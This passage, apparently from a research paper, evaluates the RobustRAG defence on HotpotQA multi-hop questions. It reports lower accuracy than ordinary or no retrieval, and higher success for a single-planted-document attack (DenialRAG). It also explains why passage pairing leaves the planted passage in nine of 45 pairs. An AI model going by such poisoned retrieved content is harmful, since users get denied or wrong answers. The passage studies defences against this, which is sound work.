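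RobustRAG lowers accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly need two documents. Without any attack, three models answered 43% to 46% of the questions correctly with RobustRAG and 55% to 81% with ordinary retrieval. They did better with no documents at all, answering 56% to 82% correctly. Attacks using a single planted document were also most successful against RobustRAG on HotpotQA. DenialRAG's success rate was between 10% and 42% there, compared with between 3% and 19% on the other two sets of questions.

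Giving the model two passages at a time doesn't solve the problem. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and only one pair contains both the director's name and the birthplace. If the attacker replaces one of the eight irrelevant passages, the planted passage appears in nine pairs.
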